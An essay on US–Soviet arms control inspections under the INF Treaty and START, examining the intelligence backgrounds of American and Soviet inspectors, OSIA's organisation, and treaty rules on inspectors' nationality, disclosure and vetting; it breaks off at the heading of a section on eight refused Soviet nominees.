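# Intelligence personnel and tolerated collection in US–Soviet arms control inspections

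## What could American and Soviet inspectors inspect?

From the summer of 1988, American and Soviet officials regularly visited each other's missile bases, depots and factories to check compliance with arms control treaties. Two treaties set the rules for these on-site inspections, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 (the INF Treaty) and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START). Under both, each country sent its own citizens to inspect the other rather than relying on an international body, an arrangement called party-on-party inspection. Soviet leaders had feared for decades that foreign inspectors would be spies, and some of the American inspectors had earlier been military attachés, embassy officers who report on the host country's armed forces. Whether the fear was justified depends first on what the inspectors had a right to see.

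### The two treaties

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on December 8, 1987, and it took effect on June 1, 1988. It gave both countries three years to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers and support equipment, and banned them from ever building or flight-testing such missiles again. The ban covered missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones. The Soviet weapon that most worried Western governments was the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. The main American missiles were the Pershing II and a ground-launched cruise missile. By May 1991, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. More than two thirds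 of them were Soviet.

START dealt with the long-range weapons that the INF Treaty had not covered: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. It set limits on these weapons but banned none of them outright. The Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections* lists the main limits for each side as 6,000 warheads, under the treaty's counting rules, and 3,600 metric tons of throw-weight, the total load that a side's ballistic missiles can lift. START took effect only in 1994. Its negotiators built on the INF model, but it had twelve types of inspection, compared with the INF Treaty's five, and an inspection protocol of well over a hundred pages. Most START visits checked declared numbers at a base or counted the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads, on a deployed missile.

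### Moscow changes its mind

American negotiators had been asking for on-site inspection for more than thirty years. Moscow had refused since 1946, when the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan that an international organisation should inspect all atomic facilities without limit. Two years later the Soviet representative at the United Nations, Jacob Malik, called it folly to disclose everything and then watch others invent a pretext for dropping disarmament once they had learned what they wanted. Nikita Khrushchev made a similar objection when he told the diplomat Averell Harriman that the Americans were like a cat that promised to eat only the mice and leave the bacon in the room alone. The Arms Control Association points out that Washington sometimes proposed inspections simply to embarrass the Soviets.

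The settled Soviet position was that inspectors could watch disarmament, such as the destruction of a missile, but could not look at the weapons that remained. Gorbachev abandoned this position in a speech in Prague in April 1987, saying that inspection had to cover the missiles and launchers left after reductions, including those on combat duty, as well as factories, test ranges and training centres. Soviet negotiators in Geneva were soon proposing inspections that the Americans could not accept.

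The few agreements before the INF Treaty that allowed inspection kept inspectors well away from the most important weapons. The closest precedent was the Stockholm Document of 1986, which let teams of four officers observe large military exercises in Europe. *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, a chapter of Harahan's official history of the American inspectors, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), counts five such inspections in 1987, one of them American. Another chapter says the two sides could carry out more than 340 inspections in the INF Treaty's first year.

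### Five kinds of visit

Everything started from a list. In a memorandum attached to the INF Treaty each government declared where its missiles, launchers and support equipment were and how many stood at each place, and it updated the figures every six months. The Soviet Union declared 130 sites, some of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The United States declared 31, at home and in five countries of Western Europe. Inspectors could go to these places and nowhere else. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*, made a point of reminding his audience that this was no "anyplace, anytime" regime. Lajoie was the first director of the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA), the Defense Department body that the United States created in January 1988 to conduct and host inspections. (His own site counts differ a little from the official history's, partly because he counted activities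 and locations separately.)

The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Treaty Mission* describes the five types of inspection. In the first, the baseline inspections of July and August 1988, teams counted what was at each site and compared it with the declaration. During elimination inspections, a team watched the hosts burn, crush, cut up or launch the missiles. Once a base had given up its INF role, inspectors made a close-out inspection to confirm that nothing of that role remained. Short-notice inspections let a team return to a listed site, active or closed, with only hours of warning. Each side could make 20 of these a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. Portal monitoring was a permanent watch at the gates of one factory in each country.

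Inspections were most frequent in the summer of 1988. In sixty days, American teams carried out 114 baseline inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31, according to the history's chapter on that period, available from the Federation of American Scientists. The 130th Soviet site was the factory at Votkinsk, where resident inspectors took up their posts instead. The Arms Control Association counts 851 INF inspections in the thirteen years to 2001, about 60 percent of them by Americans. Americans carried out more because the lists included far more Soviet sites.

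### A short-notice visit, from landing to signature

A visit began with a message between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the offices in Washington and Moscow that exchanged treaty notices. The Washington center gave sixteen hours' warning of the first American team, which flew to Moscow on July 1, 1988 for a baseline inspection. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections*, the message gave the arrival time, the names of the inspectors and aircrew, and the hour at which the team chief would name the site, but not the site itself. Short-notice teams withheld their destination in the same way.

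The team had at most ten members, at least two of whom had to speak the hosts' language. It landed at an agreed point of entry, either Moscow or a city in eastern Siberia in the Soviet Union, and either Washington or San Francisco in the United States. Escorts, officials of the inspected Party who accompanied the inspectors and controlled their movements, met the team there and examined its equipment. The team chief then had up to a day to declare the type of inspection and identify the site by name and coordinates. In April 1989, for example, two Soviet teams landed in Washington and chose a missile storage facility at Huntsville, Alabama, and a former launch test complex near Cape Canaveral (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989).

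The hosts had nine hours after the declaration to get the team to the site, hence the name "short-notice." This was a tight limit in a country the size of the Soviet Union. Moscow was the point of entry for 72 bases and support facilities in the western part of the country. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Short-Notice Inspections*, neither government could have met the deadline without keeping aircraft ready for the purpose.

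At the site, the hosts had one hour to give the briefing and safety instructions. If the base was still active, the escorts also handed over a count of the treaty items present and a diagram showing where they were. The inspectors then had 24 hours for the inspection. Under the inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, they could split into groups of two or more, patrol the perimeter and post people at the exits. They could look into any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold a treaty item. Most of the work was counting and measuring, with tapes and portable scales. The team chief and the senior escort could agree to add up to eight hours, but they never did so in the first three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment*.

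If something did not match the declaration, the inspectors asked the escorts to explain it. If the explanation did not settle the matter, they included the question in their report with a photograph. They had to finish the report at the site within four hours after the inspection. Both team chiefs signed it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* notes, and each side kept a copy. The team then returned to its point of entry and had to leave the country within 24 hours. Unresolved questions could go to the Special Verification Commission, a joint US–Soviet body in Geneva. The inspectors did not decide whether the other side had broken the treaty. Lajoie described his job as recording findings and sending the data to Washington, where other officials made that judgement.

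### Votkinsk and Magna

For portal monitoring, resident inspectors watched a factory's exits around the clock for anything large enough to contain a treaty-limited item. Each side could station up to 30 of them. They could patrol the fence and check vehicles at the gates, but they could not enter the plant.

American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, where a plant that had assembled SS-20s was now assembling SS-25s. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which was an ICBM. The two missiles looked much alike, with similar first stages, canisters and railcars, so a railcar leaving Votkinsk could carry an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* gives the differences that mattered: the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 three, and the second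 stage measured 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. To rule out hidden SS-20s, the inspectors weighed and measured the railcars, had canisters opened eight times a year, and later used an X-ray machine to see through the railcar and canister together.

The Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, did not have this problem. It had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987, and the United States opened it to Soviet inspectors for the sake of reciprocity. The two sides' equipment reflected this difference. The Americans planned an infrared device that would display each container's profile on a screen. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Missile Inspectors* reported that the Soviets would use three long sticks with the metres painted on them.

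Both first teams took up their posts in early July 1988. Colonel Douglas Englund's team at Votkinsk had 19 inspectors, including him, and five more from an advance party brought it to 24. Colonel Anatoly Samarin's team at Magna had 22. These team sizes come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. The limit was 30 inspectors per team.

### Satellites and inspectors

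Inspectors never had to verify the treaties alone. Each side also monitored them with its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, which are called national technical means when used for this purpose. As satellites improved in the 1960s, they made inspection less necessary for some kinds of limits, and the arms talks of the 1970s went ahead without inspection.

Under the INF Treaty, satellites and inspectors covered each other's gaps. Satellites could photograph territory where inspectors had no right to go, so finding missiles hidden away from the listed sites was left to national technical means. Inspectors could check under roofs and inside canisters, where satellites could not see. They could also correct misread images. The Arms Control Association gives an example from Iraq in 2003, when American officials presented images of supposed decontamination trucks at a suspected chemical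 weapons site. The vehicles were probably water trucks, and UN inspectors had already seen them up close.

Some people at the time thought the negotiators had provided for too much inspection. A 1988 Los Angeles Times opinion article, *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, attributed the prominence of on-site inspection in the treaty to politics, arguing that after years of claims that the Soviets cheated, the public had come to think it essential. This is probably partly right, since inspections continued for a decade after the last declared missile was gone. The objection is weaker at Votkinsk, where the question was what a closed canister contained.

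### Collection, background and tasking

But the same arrangement gave Americans at the factory a regular close look at the SS-25, a modern Soviet ICBM that the treaty did not ban. Lajoie said openly that his people were "poking around a Soviet ICBM to verify a treaty pertaining only to IRBM" (intermediate-range missiles). At SS-20 bases that had become SS-25 bases, short-notice teams could also measure the neutrons coming from each canister, because the SS-20's three warheads give a different pattern from the SS-25's one. The hosts had to open any canister whose reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50 percent, and the inspectors could also pick one at random for opening.

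All of this was verification, since the inspectors needed it to rule out a hidden SS-20. Collateral collection means gathering information during an inspection that is not needed to verify the treaty. An inspector who measures the second stage of an SS-25 is verifying, but if he also memorises the guards' routine or the condition of the rail line, he is doing collateral collection. An escort standing alongside may see no difference. The boundary also depends on the treaty. START limited ICBMs, so facts about the SS-25 that were irrelevant under the INF Treaty could become legitimate to inspect.

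An intelligence background is past service in an intelligence, attaché or similar post. Intelligence tasking is a current instruction from an intelligence service to collect particular information. The two are easily confused, as they were in much of the suspicion about inspectors. A former attaché may go to a missile base with orders only to count, while a missile mechanic with no intelligence background may arrive with a list of questions from an intelligence service. Collateral collection does not require tasking, because a trained person standing beside a missile will notice things without being asked to. A career history can establish an intelligence background, but evidence of tasking has to come from elsewhere, such as an order, a list of questions or the word of someone who gave or received them.

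Lajoie's case shows that an inspector's background determined little about what he could inspect. Lajoie had been the US Army attaché in Moscow, and he recalled that in that job he would have been in serious trouble for coming within 100 miles of the test range at Kapustin Yar. In August 1988 he went there openly, leading an inspection team, to see an SS-20 destroyed. When it began to rain, several of his inspectors took shelter inside the missile's canister.

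## Who were the inspectors, and what ties did they have to intelligence?

Lajoie was one of several former Moscow attachés among the first American inspectors. Some of his colleagues had spent years watching Soviet troops in East Germany, and others had worked on reconnaissance aircraft or at listening stations. But OSIA itself was not an intelligence agency. Its director answered to the Pentagon official in charge of buying weapons, and the published summary of its charter lists no intelligence work.

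### A Pentagon agency with outside deputies

Before 1988 the US government had no organisation that could conduct or host arms inspections. *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997) reports that Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 296 on January 15 of that year, ordering the Secretary of Defense to create one. William Taft, the deputy secretary, established the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) eleven days later. The State Department had wanted to put it under the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Agency to Check Treaty Compliance* called the outcome a victory of sorts for the Pentagon, which also had to pay for the new agency.

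The Secretary of Defense appointed OSIA's director, with the agreement of the Secretary of State and the approval of the President. The director reported to the under secretary of defense for acquisition. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for acquisition and for policy formed a committee that oversaw the agency and passed it policy guidance from an interagency group. Harahan's description of the committee includes no intelligence official. The intelligence agencies may still have influenced the guidance, since interagency groups on arms control normally included the CIA.

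Harahan writes that the agency's first charter gave it two main responsibilities, conducting inspections and hosting them. He was probably summarising Pentagon directive TS-5134.2, dated January 28, 1988. A later directive, the Department of Defense's *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (1996), lists it among its references. The prefix TS stands for top secret, so a published summary may well leave things out. Any omissions can only be guessed at, though counterintelligence arrangements would be reason enough to classify the text.

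OSIA's three deputy directors came from outside the Pentagon. The head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency appointed the principal deputy, George Rueckert, a career diplomat who had helped negotiate the INF Treaty. The Secretary of State nominated Raymond Smith, who had served in the Moscow embassy, as deputy for international negotiations. The director of the FBI chose Edward Curran as deputy for counterintelligence, the work of detecting and thwarting foreign spying and recruitment.

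Having an FBI man near the top gave the inspection agency a tie to intelligence, but a defensive one. His office had to consider Soviet attempts to recruit American inspectors, especially those living at Votkinsk, for whom it drew up a special plan. The FBI handled counterintelligence operations against Soviet inspectors in the United States. Some American escorts had similar duties. Pentagon sources told the Los Angeles Times that escorts would check that the visitors were not using inspections as a cover for spying.

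OSIA and the State Department also staffed a small Arms Control Implementation Unit at the American embassy in Moscow to help inspection teams enter and leave the country. They did so because the treaty required an accredited diplomat to meet each team as soon as its aircraft landed, and Washington expected to conduct more than 150 inspections in the first year. The defence attachés worked in the same embassy, but this alone does not show that they were involved with the unit.

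### Officers, linguists and missile specialists

About 40 people reported for work at OSIA's temporary offices at Buzzard Point in Washington on February 8, 1988. By mid-March, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Setting Up An Agency*, OSIA had identified 200 inspectors, 20 of them team chiefs, and 50 escorts. Willford puts the agency's total staff at only 241 at the end of 1990, so many of the early inspectors were probably on loan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* mentioned 300 government employees from military and civilian agencies practising for inspections in the spring of 1988. We could learn a good deal about the inspectors' ties to intelligence from a list of the agencies that lent them.

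Lajoie interviewed and chose every team chief himself. He had no time to write detailed guidance or design a full training programme, and a team at a Soviet missile base would be out of contact with Washington, so he wanted people who could manage without instructions. "I wanted someone who was familiar with the Soviet environment," he recalled, but he mostly wanted somebody whose judgement he could trust. The first 20 team chiefs were majors, lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents. Most had at least 15 years' service, an advanced degree, good Russian and experience of command.

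These requirements largely explain the inspectors' intelligence backgrounds. An American officer in the 1980s had few ways to get to know the Soviet military first-hand. He could have served as an attaché in Moscow or another Warsaw Pact capital, or in the liaison mission in East Germany. Otherwise, he could have studied Soviet forces from a distance in an intelligence job. Anyone who picked inspectors for language and experience would have chosen many of these people, and so would anyone who picked them only to collect intelligence. The staff list therefore cannot show which purpose guided the selection.

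The attachés had the clearest ties to intelligence, because the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, runs the American attaché system. Like Lajoie, the two colonels in charge of portal monitoring, Douglas Englund of the Army and George Connell of the Marines, had been attachés in Moscow. Other officers were foreign area officers, whom the Army trains in the language, politics and armed forces of one region. They often become attachés, but they also work as planners, advisers and liaison officers, so the title does not always mean an intelligence background.

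Russian linguists made up a large share of OSIA's first enlisted staff. They interpreted for the American teams in the Soviet Union and escorted Soviet inspectors in the United States. In Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart*, Scott Ritter says many of the Russian specialists had come from sensitive intelligence postings on submarines, ships and reconnaissance aircraft and at ground listening stations. Ritter was a Marine lieutenant who joined OSIA at the start and later became a UN inspector in Iraq. Not every linguist had an obvious intelligence past. Lieutenant Tamara Suwalow McKenna of the Coast Guard had studied at the Coast Guard Academy and George Mason University, and she took part in 34 inspections in two years. She told an interviewer in 1990 that before the first ones she had mainly worried about not knowing the technical vocabulary.

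The missile specialists came from Pershing II battalions and cruise missile wings, the units whose weapons the treaty abolished, and they knew how a missile unit stores and moves its equipment. Navy Commander John Williams led a technical team to six Soviet elimination sites. At each site, the team measured one randomly chosen missile, launcher and piece of support equipment for each missile type present, and every later American team used its figures. OSIA also hired contractors, according to *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* in The Moscow Times. The advance party at Votkinsk included one specialist from Sandia National Laboratory, which was developing monitoring equipment for the gates, and one from the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division.

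Ritter's recruitment shows that an intelligence background might have little to do with who was chosen. He was an intelligence officer in an artillery battalion when the Pentagon asked the Marine Corps for a major who spoke Russian. The Corps could not find a major or a captain who did, so it sent Ritter because his file recorded that he had studied the language. Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley, who was training the teams, questioned him in Russian about the treaty and rejected him as an inspector because his Russian was too poor. Ritter still went to Votkinsk, but as a counterintelligence officer.

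This is one participant's account, written almost thirty years later. Ritter dates the start of inspections to the summer of 1987, before Reagan and Gorbachev had signed the treaty; they began in 1988. The mistake matters little for the story in the corridor, which fits what Lajoie and Willford report about the importance of Russian, but it is a reason for caution about details that only Ritter supplies.

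It is harder to say how many inspectors had intelligence backgrounds. Willford lists the kinds of careers the first officers had but does not say how many officers had each. Before the agency opened, the State Department and the Pentagon were still arguing about how many technical experts and how many intelligence specialists to put on each team, and State wanted at least one diplomat on every team. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* reported that the leading staff would include people "trained in engineering and intelligence." The evidence is good that intelligence experience was common among the senior officers, but it shows only that some of the other inspectors had it.

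### The Military Liaison Missions

The inspectors with the most relevant experience came from the US Military Liaison Mission. The American and Soviet armies in Germany had each accredited a small team to the other since just after the Second World War. The American team of 14 had its headquarters in Potsdam, in East Germany, and also worked from West Berlin, while its Soviet counterpart operated in West Germany. Their official purpose was liaison, but in practice the teams drove around the countryside, within limits, and learned what they could about the other side's forces. The Los Angeles Times used the phrase "legalized spying" and described the missions as the closest existing parallel to treaty inspection. Ritter writes that the members' real though unstated job was to spy.

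In March 1985 a Soviet sentry shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, a member of the American mission, near a tank storage building about 100 miles northwest of Berlin. Lajoie was then the mission's chief, and Kelley, the officer who later rejected Ritter, was its naval representative. An obituary of Lajoie in the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, describes a meeting five days later at which Lajoie repeatedly asked the Soviet general Grigori Krivosheyev whether he felt any remorse. Krivosheyev answered "Nyet!" and began denouncing the US government, and the two Americans walked out while he was still talking.

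Four months after the shooting, a Soviet army truck ran into the back of Lajoie's vehicle and broke bones around his eye. His son-in-law told the newspaper that Lajoie was convinced the Soviets had done it on purpose. Washington protested at first but later accepted that it might have been an accident.

Three years later both men were inspectors. Kelley led the first American inspection team into the Soviet Union on July 1, 1988, and Lajoie went with him. According to Ritter, many other former members of the mission joined OSIA, including several who had served in it when Nicholson died. Their skills carried over easily to inspections, because liaison officers had to recognise Soviet equipment quickly, often from its outline or the vehicles around it, and keep calm when Soviet soldiers became hostile. The mission had also searched by jeep for the missiles that the Soviet Union was moving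 into Eastern Europe in the early 1980s. Some of the Soviet sites listed in the INF Treaty were in East Germany, so former members may have inspected missiles they had once tried to find.

Still, officers at the liaison mission were there only to observe, and they got as close as they dared to things the Soviets wanted to hide, while an OSIA inspector went to a listed site with an escort to check a specific number of missiles. The Americans also did not hide who these people were. Krivosheyev had met Lajoie and Kelley face to face, and the press printed Lajoie's history as soon as his name came up for the job. The Soviet government must have known that it was admitting men who had spent years watching its army.

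Nearly all of Lajoie's career before OSIA prepared him for this sort of work. He served two tours in Vietnam as an intelligence officer and studied Russian from 1967 to 1970. He went to Moscow as assistant Army attaché in 1973 and returned as Army attaché from 1981 to 1983. After three years at the liaison mission he became defence attaché in Paris, and he held that post when the Pentagon chose him to run OSIA. He also commanded a battalion at Fort Bragg. His staff seem to have shared his interests, since he told reporters just before the first inspections that they were "all truly excited about the access" they would have to Soviet missile forces.

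Some accounts also give him a senior post at the CIA after OSIA. Willford records only that he left for a new assignment in January 1991, after being selected for promotion to major general, and the Sun Journal does not report what he did between then and his retirement from the Army in 1994. Neither source confirms or rules out the CIA post. If he held it, that would suggest the CIA valued what he knew, but it would not show what instructions he or his inspectors had in 1988.

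### Did anyone give the inspectors intelligence tasks?

In January 1988, while Lajoie was still in Paris, the Los Angeles Times reported that inspectors would be "responsible for collection of military and industrial intelligence during inspections." It gave no source for this claim. The next sentence, on the escorts' counterintelligence duties, cited Pentagon sources, and the same people may have supplied both. But OSIA had no staff yet, and the article called it the Defense Inspection Agency. The report is reasonable evidence of what some people in the Pentagon expected, but it does not show whether anyone later tasked a team with a list of intelligence questions.

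A senior official of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency expected something similar. He told the newspaper that inspectors should not become so absorbed in "this side matter of collecting intelligence" that they forgot to verify the treaty. He probably would not have given this warning unless he expected inspectors to collect some intelligence, but they could have done so incidentally, without being tasked to.

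In February 1988 the CIA's deputy director made a statement to the Senate's intelligence committee on the resources for monitoring the treaty. The CIA's declassified file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), reveals very little because the agency withheld 178 pages in one block. The released pages include a public speech by the arms negotiator Paul Nitze and a cutting from the New York City Tribune. The statement may have dealt with inspectors, or only with satellites and analysts.

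Sources told the Tribune that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had asked the director of the DIA to reduce his estimate of the Soviet SS-20 force. At the time, Moscow was declaring about 650 missiles, and critics suspected a hidden reserve. If this is true, the DIA had good reason to want the inspectors' counts. But it did not have to task anyone to get them, because the inspectors were already counting SS-20s under the treaty and their reports went to Washington. Much of what intelligence analysts wanted from inspections was probably ordinary treaty information like this.

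A former official writing in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, supports this reading. The writer calls INF inspections one of the main tools of the time for working out what Moscow was doing with its missiles, and refers to "my successors in the Intelligence Community." Intelligence officials therefore used the inspections. However, the writer is discussing whether a new Russian missile violated the treaty, and does not mention collateral collection.

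The 1996 Pentagon directive required the DIA's director to supply intelligence support, including analysis and extra personnel, when OSIA's director asked for it. The support was for a programme that helped American sites protect their secrets from foreign inspectors. Information went from the DIA to OSIA; if the DIA had been using OSIA's inspectors as collectors, one would expect it to go the other way. The directive came eight years after the first inspections, and it does not cover what the DIA may have asked of the teams that went abroad.

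Inspection teams bound for Moscow assembled in Frankfurt, and those bound for Siberia assembled at Yokota Air Base near Tokyo. OSIA's field office at Frankfurt handed out equipment and gave the inspectors their final instructions. An intelligence officer could have added a few questions there and collected the answers when the team returned. Once home, inspectors presumably talked about what they had seen, some of them to old colleagues in attaché or intelligence offices. Both points are inferences from the inspectors' travel arrangements and careers. Showing that intelligence officers formally debriefed returning inspectors, by questioning them and writing up the answers, would require better evidence.

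The best evidence that intelligence agencies tasked inspectors would be a list of questions from the DIA or from the CIA's Arms Control Intelligence Staff, which handled the agency's work on treaties. Notes of a debriefing or a congressional report describing one would be almost as good. The official histories are unlikely to contain any of this. Harahan says the Pentagon and other agencies reviewed his manuscript at length before he received approval to publish in February 1993. Without such a document, the case for tasking rests on one unattributed sentence in a newspaper and on what is known of the inspectors' pasts. Somebody probably asked at least some inspectors to look out for particular things, given whom they knew and where they were going. But such documents would normally be secret, so their absence from the public record is weak evidence either way.

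### The Soviet inspectors

The Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, under the Defense Ministry, managed both the inspectors and escorts and the exchange of treaty notices, two jobs that Washington kept separate. Its chief was Major General Vladimir Medvedev of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that operated the Soviet Union's land-based nuclear missiles. He had worked on the General Staff and with the Soviet group in Geneva that prepared the final treaty documents. His known career included nothing comparable to Lajoie's years as an attaché.

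Medvedev gave a similar description of his staff to Krasnaya Zvezda, the Defense Ministry's newspaper. He called the inspectors "highly skilled specialists, mainly missilemen," according to the translation that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Most were senior officers, apart from some young translators, and the average age was a little over 40. By his account, the Soviet teams resembled the American missile specialists more than the American team chiefs. This is believable, since the Soviet armed forces had many missile officers and the work suited them.

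However, Medvedev was speaking to his own ministry's newspaper, which was unlikely to print that some of his inspectors were spies. The word "mainly" also allows for other kinds of officer, and career missile officers could still have been given intelligence tasks.

American officials assumed that some of the Soviet inspectors worked for the KGB, the state security service, or the GRU, the military intelligence service. Washington rejected eight Soviet nominees in June 1988 because it suspected them of intelligence links, according to unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *8 Soviet Missile Pact Inspectors Barred as Spies* (1988). When ten Soviet inspectors visited the General Dynamics plant in San Diego, an unnamed American official said in the same newspaper's *Increase in Espionage Feared* that the FBI would be watching closely, because most of its local agents had never seen a real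 KGB officer and these would be "10 of the best."

He offered no names or evidence, and the claim is hard to take literally. A team made up only of KGB officers would have had no room for the missile specialists who did the measuring. Spies in a military delegation would also more likely have come from the GRU, the military's own intelligence service. The same article contains an FBI estimate that the Soviets traditionally gave about 35 percent of their diplomatic posts to intelligence officers. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that some inspectors were intelligence officers too, but the estimate can't be used to work out how many, because the inspectors came from a Defense Ministry office and needed technical skills that most diplomats did not.

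None of these reports names an inspector as a KGB or GRU officer or gives anyone's service record. The suspicions came from American officials, most of them anonymous, who had a professional interest in taking the threat seriously. Better evidence, if it exists, is probably in Russian memoirs and personnel files. The Americans' backgrounds are easier to establish, largely because OSIA published histories of itself and its officers talked to the press. Historians who had only an interview with Lajoie in a Pentagon newspaper might well conclude that the American inspectors, too, were mainly missilemen.

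## What did the treaties say about inspectors' loyalty and information?

An intelligence background did not disqualify anyone from inspecting under the INF Treaty or START. A legally binding inspection protocol attached to each treaty set out who could inspect, whom the host could turn away and what inspectors could do with the information they gathered. Under these rules, inspectors answered only to their own governments, and the host had no power over what they told those governments afterwards.

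### Citizens of the inspecting Party

Under both protocols, inspectors had to be citizens of the country that sent them, so the United States could not send a West German officer to a Soviet missile base in East Germany, and the Soviet Union could not include Czechoslovak engineers on its teams.

The rule also excluded neutral inspectors. Some people had suggested including nationals of third countries on the teams, reasoning that the rest of the world would believe them if they reported a violation. In *Legal Aspects of Bilateral Arms Control Treaties*, Graham and Ifft (1991) thought neither government was likely to accept this, because the subject was too sensitive for outsiders and a government making an accusation in front of third parties might expose the secret sources behind it. Thomas Graham was general counsel of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and Edward Ifft was the State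 Department's senior representative at the START talks, so both knew the American side's thinking well.

The INF protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, also gave inspectors the right to telephone their embassy throughout an inspection, on a line that the host provided and could presumably listen to. They did not have to swear to be impartial or refuse instructions from their own government. The closest thing to such a duty was a rule that the monthly report from a monitored factory had to be factual, which applied only to what the inspectors wrote.

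### Who controlled the information?

Section VI(2) of the INF protocol barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned "except with the express permission of the inspecting Party." The ban still applied after they stopped being inspectors.

An American inspector returning from Votkinsk therefore needed only Washington's permission to talk about it, and Washington could allow him to brief the CIA. Arguably, he didn't need permission for that briefing, because reporting to his own government is not disclosure to an outsider.

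The START negotiators kept the rule almost word for word, and it is again Section VI(2) in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. They extended it to "monitors", START's name for the resident inspectors at factories, and changed the INF text's "received" to "obtained". The change of verb was probably a matter of drafting, since the US government's legal commentary on the treaty, *START I*, does not discuss it. "Obtained" might still seem to fit what an inspector found out for himself better than what his escorts told him.

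According to that commentary, inspectors must stay silent unless "their own government permits it." American officials assumed that the two governments would permit disclosure only in line with Article VIII(6), START's rule on releasing treaty data to the public, but the negotiators did not write this assumption into the clause. In any case, a rule about public release has little bearing on information passed between parts of a government.

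Graham and Ifft saw a different use for the INF clause. They worried that a Soviet inspector might see trade secrets in an American factory, and thought a legal duty of silence could protect those secrets and set a useful precedent for other treaties. They considered the risk small under START, because inspectors would mostly be counting things and few companies competed to build strategic missiles. The clause would have forbidden an inspector to sell what he had seen to another company, but it gave no protection against the Soviet government, which could permit its own inspector to speak and also owned the Soviet missile factories.

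The host received a copy of the official inspection report, with every recorded measurement. However, the *START I* commentary points out that the recording procedure did not cover measurements that inspectors "do not wish to record officially." An inspector could apparently measure an object, leave the figure out of the report and take it home in his notebook, which his hosts could not read because his papers had the same protection as a diplomat's. This was only the American interpretation, but US officials evidently saw nothing improper in unrecorded measurements.

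START gave the host more say over the press. Journalists could not accompany an inspection and could interview inspectors only if the two governments agreed in each case.

### Lists and refusals

Each government had to hand over its first INF lists by June 2, 1988, one day after the treaty took effect. The other government then had 20 days to respond. START used the same system with longer lists.

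| List | INF Treaty | START |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors for short visits | Up to 200 names. The host could refuse someone only for a past crime, sentence or expulsion. | Up to 400 names. The host could refuse someone only for an indictment, conviction or past expulsion. |
| Resident inspectors (monitors) | Up to 200 names. The host could refuse anyone, without giving a cause. | Up to 300 names. The host could refuse anyone it found unacceptable. |
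| Aircrew | Up to 200 names, with the same grounds as for short visits. | No limit on names. The host could refuse anyone it found unacceptable. |

START's grounds for refusing short-visit inspectors were similar to the INF Treaty's but narrower. The INF protocol let a host exclude anyone it determined had ever committed a crime on its territory, even if no court had tried them, while START required at least an indictment. The INF rules also covered crimes in the basing countries, the allied states where the missiles were deployed, and expulsions by those countries. Under START, only an expulsion by the host itself counted. If Britain had expelled a Soviet officer for spying, the United States could have kept him off an INF inspection team but not off a START team.

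A Soviet military intelligence officer could be known to the FBI and still have no conviction or expulsion on his record. If he had worked under diplomatic cover, immunity protected him from prosecution. Governments usually expel diplomats who spy, but sometimes prefer to leave them in place and watch them. Under START, Washington could refuse such an officer as a monitor without explanation, but had to admit him as a short-visit inspector. The INF rules led to much the same result, unless Washington was willing to declare that he had committed espionage on American soil.

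The same rules protected the former attachés at OSIA, so Moscow could not bar Lajoie from short visits merely because he had spent years there reporting on the Soviet army.

A START list gave each person's name, date and place of birth and, if available, passport number. The inspecting Party did not have to state anyone's rank, employer or career, so the host had to search its own files for any intelligence background.

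The FBI did the background checks for the United States, and the *START I* commentary suggests that the negotiators considered its workload. They chose list sizes that gave each side enough inspectors while keeping the number of checks manageable. They also limited changes to the lists to one every 21 days, with no more than 30 new inspectors and 25 new monitors each time. A separate agreement, signed with START in July 1991, let each government check the other's first lists before the treaty took effect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Agreement on the Early Exchange of Lists* describes this procedure.

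According to the commentary, the standards for inspectors and monitors differed because inspectors stayed for less time and moved under tighter restrictions, which made them less of a counterintelligence problem. Another reason was probably that a host with an unlimited right of refusal could have rejected the visitors who knew its missiles best.

Under START, a host that objected to a newly proposed inspector only had to notify the other side. If it later objected to someone it had already accepted, it had to give a reason.

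### The eight refused Soviet nominees

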